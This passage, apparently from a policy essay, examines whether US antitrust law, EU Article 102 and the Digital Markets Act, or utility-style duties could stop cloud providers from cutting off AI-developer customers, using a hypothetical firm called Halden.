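A US company can generally choose its customers, but the Supreme Court recognised an exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. It had given up profitable business, apparently to weaken a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer boundary of section 2 liability.

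Halden could make a similar argument if a provider that had profitably rented it chips for years suddenly refused its money and kept renting the same chips to others. But Halden would first have to prove that the provider had monopoly power, and US courts rarely find this when a company's market share is below about 50%. AWS has around 28% of the world cloud market, Microsoft Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026). Halden might argue for a narrower market, such as very large clusters for AI training, where one provider's share could be higher.

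The chip shortage creates another problem for Halden because it makes a refusal harder to challenge as well as more harmful to the customer. In *Aspen Skiing*, the company's willingness to lose money suggested a bad motive. But a provider with a waiting list could cut off a rival and rent the chips to someone else the same day, so it would lose almost nothing.

### Refusal to deal in EU law

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) repeat that a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. Dominance is possible but generally unlikely below a 40% market share, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026).

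When a dominant company refuses access to its service, the legal test depends on whether it built the service for outsiders. In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice set a very demanding test: the newspaper had to show that it could not do business without the network. In the *Android Auto* case (2025), Google had refused to make an electric-car charging app work with its system for car screens. The Court did not apply the *Bronner* test, because Google had developed the system for other companies to use as well.

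A public cloud exists to serve outside customers, so the more generous test should normally apply. In June 2026 the European Commission used similar reasoning against Meta, which had barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) described the ban as, at first sight, a refusal of access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". Meta had tried replacing the ban with a fee, but the Commission considered the effect the same. It gave Meta five working days to restore free access while the investigation continued.

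The decision is encouraging for a customer that competes with its provider, because regulators had time to protect the market before reaching a final judgment. But it came almost eight months after Meta announced the ban, nearly as long as four of Halden's 60-day training runs.

A provider may still refuse access for a good reason. In the *Android Auto* case, the Court accepted that a threat to the security or integrity of the platform could justify a refusal. A provider that cut off a customer to stop an attack launched from the provider's machines would have a strong defence.

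A cloud provider would have more trouble justifying a cutoff if its only reason was that it considered a rival's lawful model too dangerous. The toolmaker Hilti defended its restrictions on competitors' nails by claiming that they were unsafe in its nail guns. In *Hilti v. Commission* (1991), an EU court ruled that a dominant company should not take it upon itself to eliminate products it regards as dangerous. Hilti could have complained to the British authorities, which already enforced product-safety laws. A cloud provider could answer that no comparable authority yet tests most AI models, and that it would be supplying the machines that made the harm possible.

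#### The EU's cloud inquiries

The EU has also begun to regulate large cloud providers without proving an abuse. Its Digital Markets Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. On 8 December 2026, the European Commission made AWS and Microsoft Azure the first cloud services on the gatekeeper list. Neither had reached the Act's normal thresholds, partly because it is hard to count the individual users behind large corporate contracts.

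In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the European Commission says it based its decision on Amazon's and Microsoft's size, their durable lead and the technical features that make it hard for customers to leave. It adds that heavy investment in AI services reinforces this position. Both companies have six months to comply. Foo (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*, reports that Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft complains that regulators ignored the growing power of Google Cloud.

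The Act will help AI customers in some ways. A gatekeeper may not use a business customer's non-public data to compete with it, so AWS could not study Halden's usage records to decide which model to build next. Kirkwood also points to a duty to let users move their data continuously and in real time. Keeping an up-to-date copy elsewhere makes a wrongful suspension far less harmful to a customer, but it also makes a justified suspension less effective against a customer who is breaking the rules.

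The Act does not give cloud customers a general right to fair and equal access. Its provision on fair access terms covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not cloud services. A third inquiry, into whether the Act suits cloud computing, is still open. It could lead to new duties, though the Commission has not promised any on suspensions.

### Treating cloud providers as utilities

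Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose going further in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that several stages of AI production, including cloud computing, are highly concentrated, and that governments should regulate them with the tools developed for railways, telephone networks and electricity companies. One is a duty of non-discrimination, which requires a company to serve similar customers on similar terms. Another is structural separation, which would keep a cloud provider from owning businesses that compete with its customers. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) warned in an earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, that concentration can discourage investment and innovation, harm users and threaten national security.

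Even if a customer wins a dispute, the cloud provider can still end the contract with 30 days' notice. Better appeals alone cannot prevent this, but a duty to serve like a utility's could, because a utility normally needs a reason to stop serving a customer. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water v. Craft* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before it cut them off. The customers had this right because state law allowed the utility to disconnect them only for cause.

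Equal treatment would be harder to define for chips than for electricity. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX differ from Halden's in price, length and size, and some of those differences have good commercial reasons. In a shortage, the provider also has to turn some customers away. A regulator would need rules for waiting lists and reserved capacity, and large customers would try to influence those rules.

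Heim and colleagues see cloud providers as useful enforcers partly because so few of them can support the largest training runs. If antitrust policy created many more providers, customers could more easily split their work or change suppliers. Structural separation would not cause that problem by itself, and it would remove much of the conflict of interest.

A cloud provider under a non-discrimination duty could still check customers' identities, obey government orders and stop attacks, as long as it treated its own models and its customers' models alike. Similarly, railways can refuse badly packed explosives, and an electricity company can disconnect a house with dangerous wiring.

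The two approaches differ on how to treat a customer who has broken no law. Suppose Halden plans to train a model that its provider sincerely considers too dangerous, but no regulator has a rule against it. Heim and colleagues would let the provider set its own safety conditions and refuse to serve Halden. Under a utility-style duty, the provider would have to serve Halden and ask the government to act.

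A cloud provider that refused to supply chips could prevent a disaster that lawmakers did not anticipate, but allowing such refusals would also let a few companies decide which of their competitors may build powerful AI. A reasonable compromise would let the provider delay the work for a short, fixed period while a public authority examined its concerns. If the authority found no reason to intervene, the provider would have to supply the chips. This would work only if the authority had enough expertise to assess the model and could decide within days.
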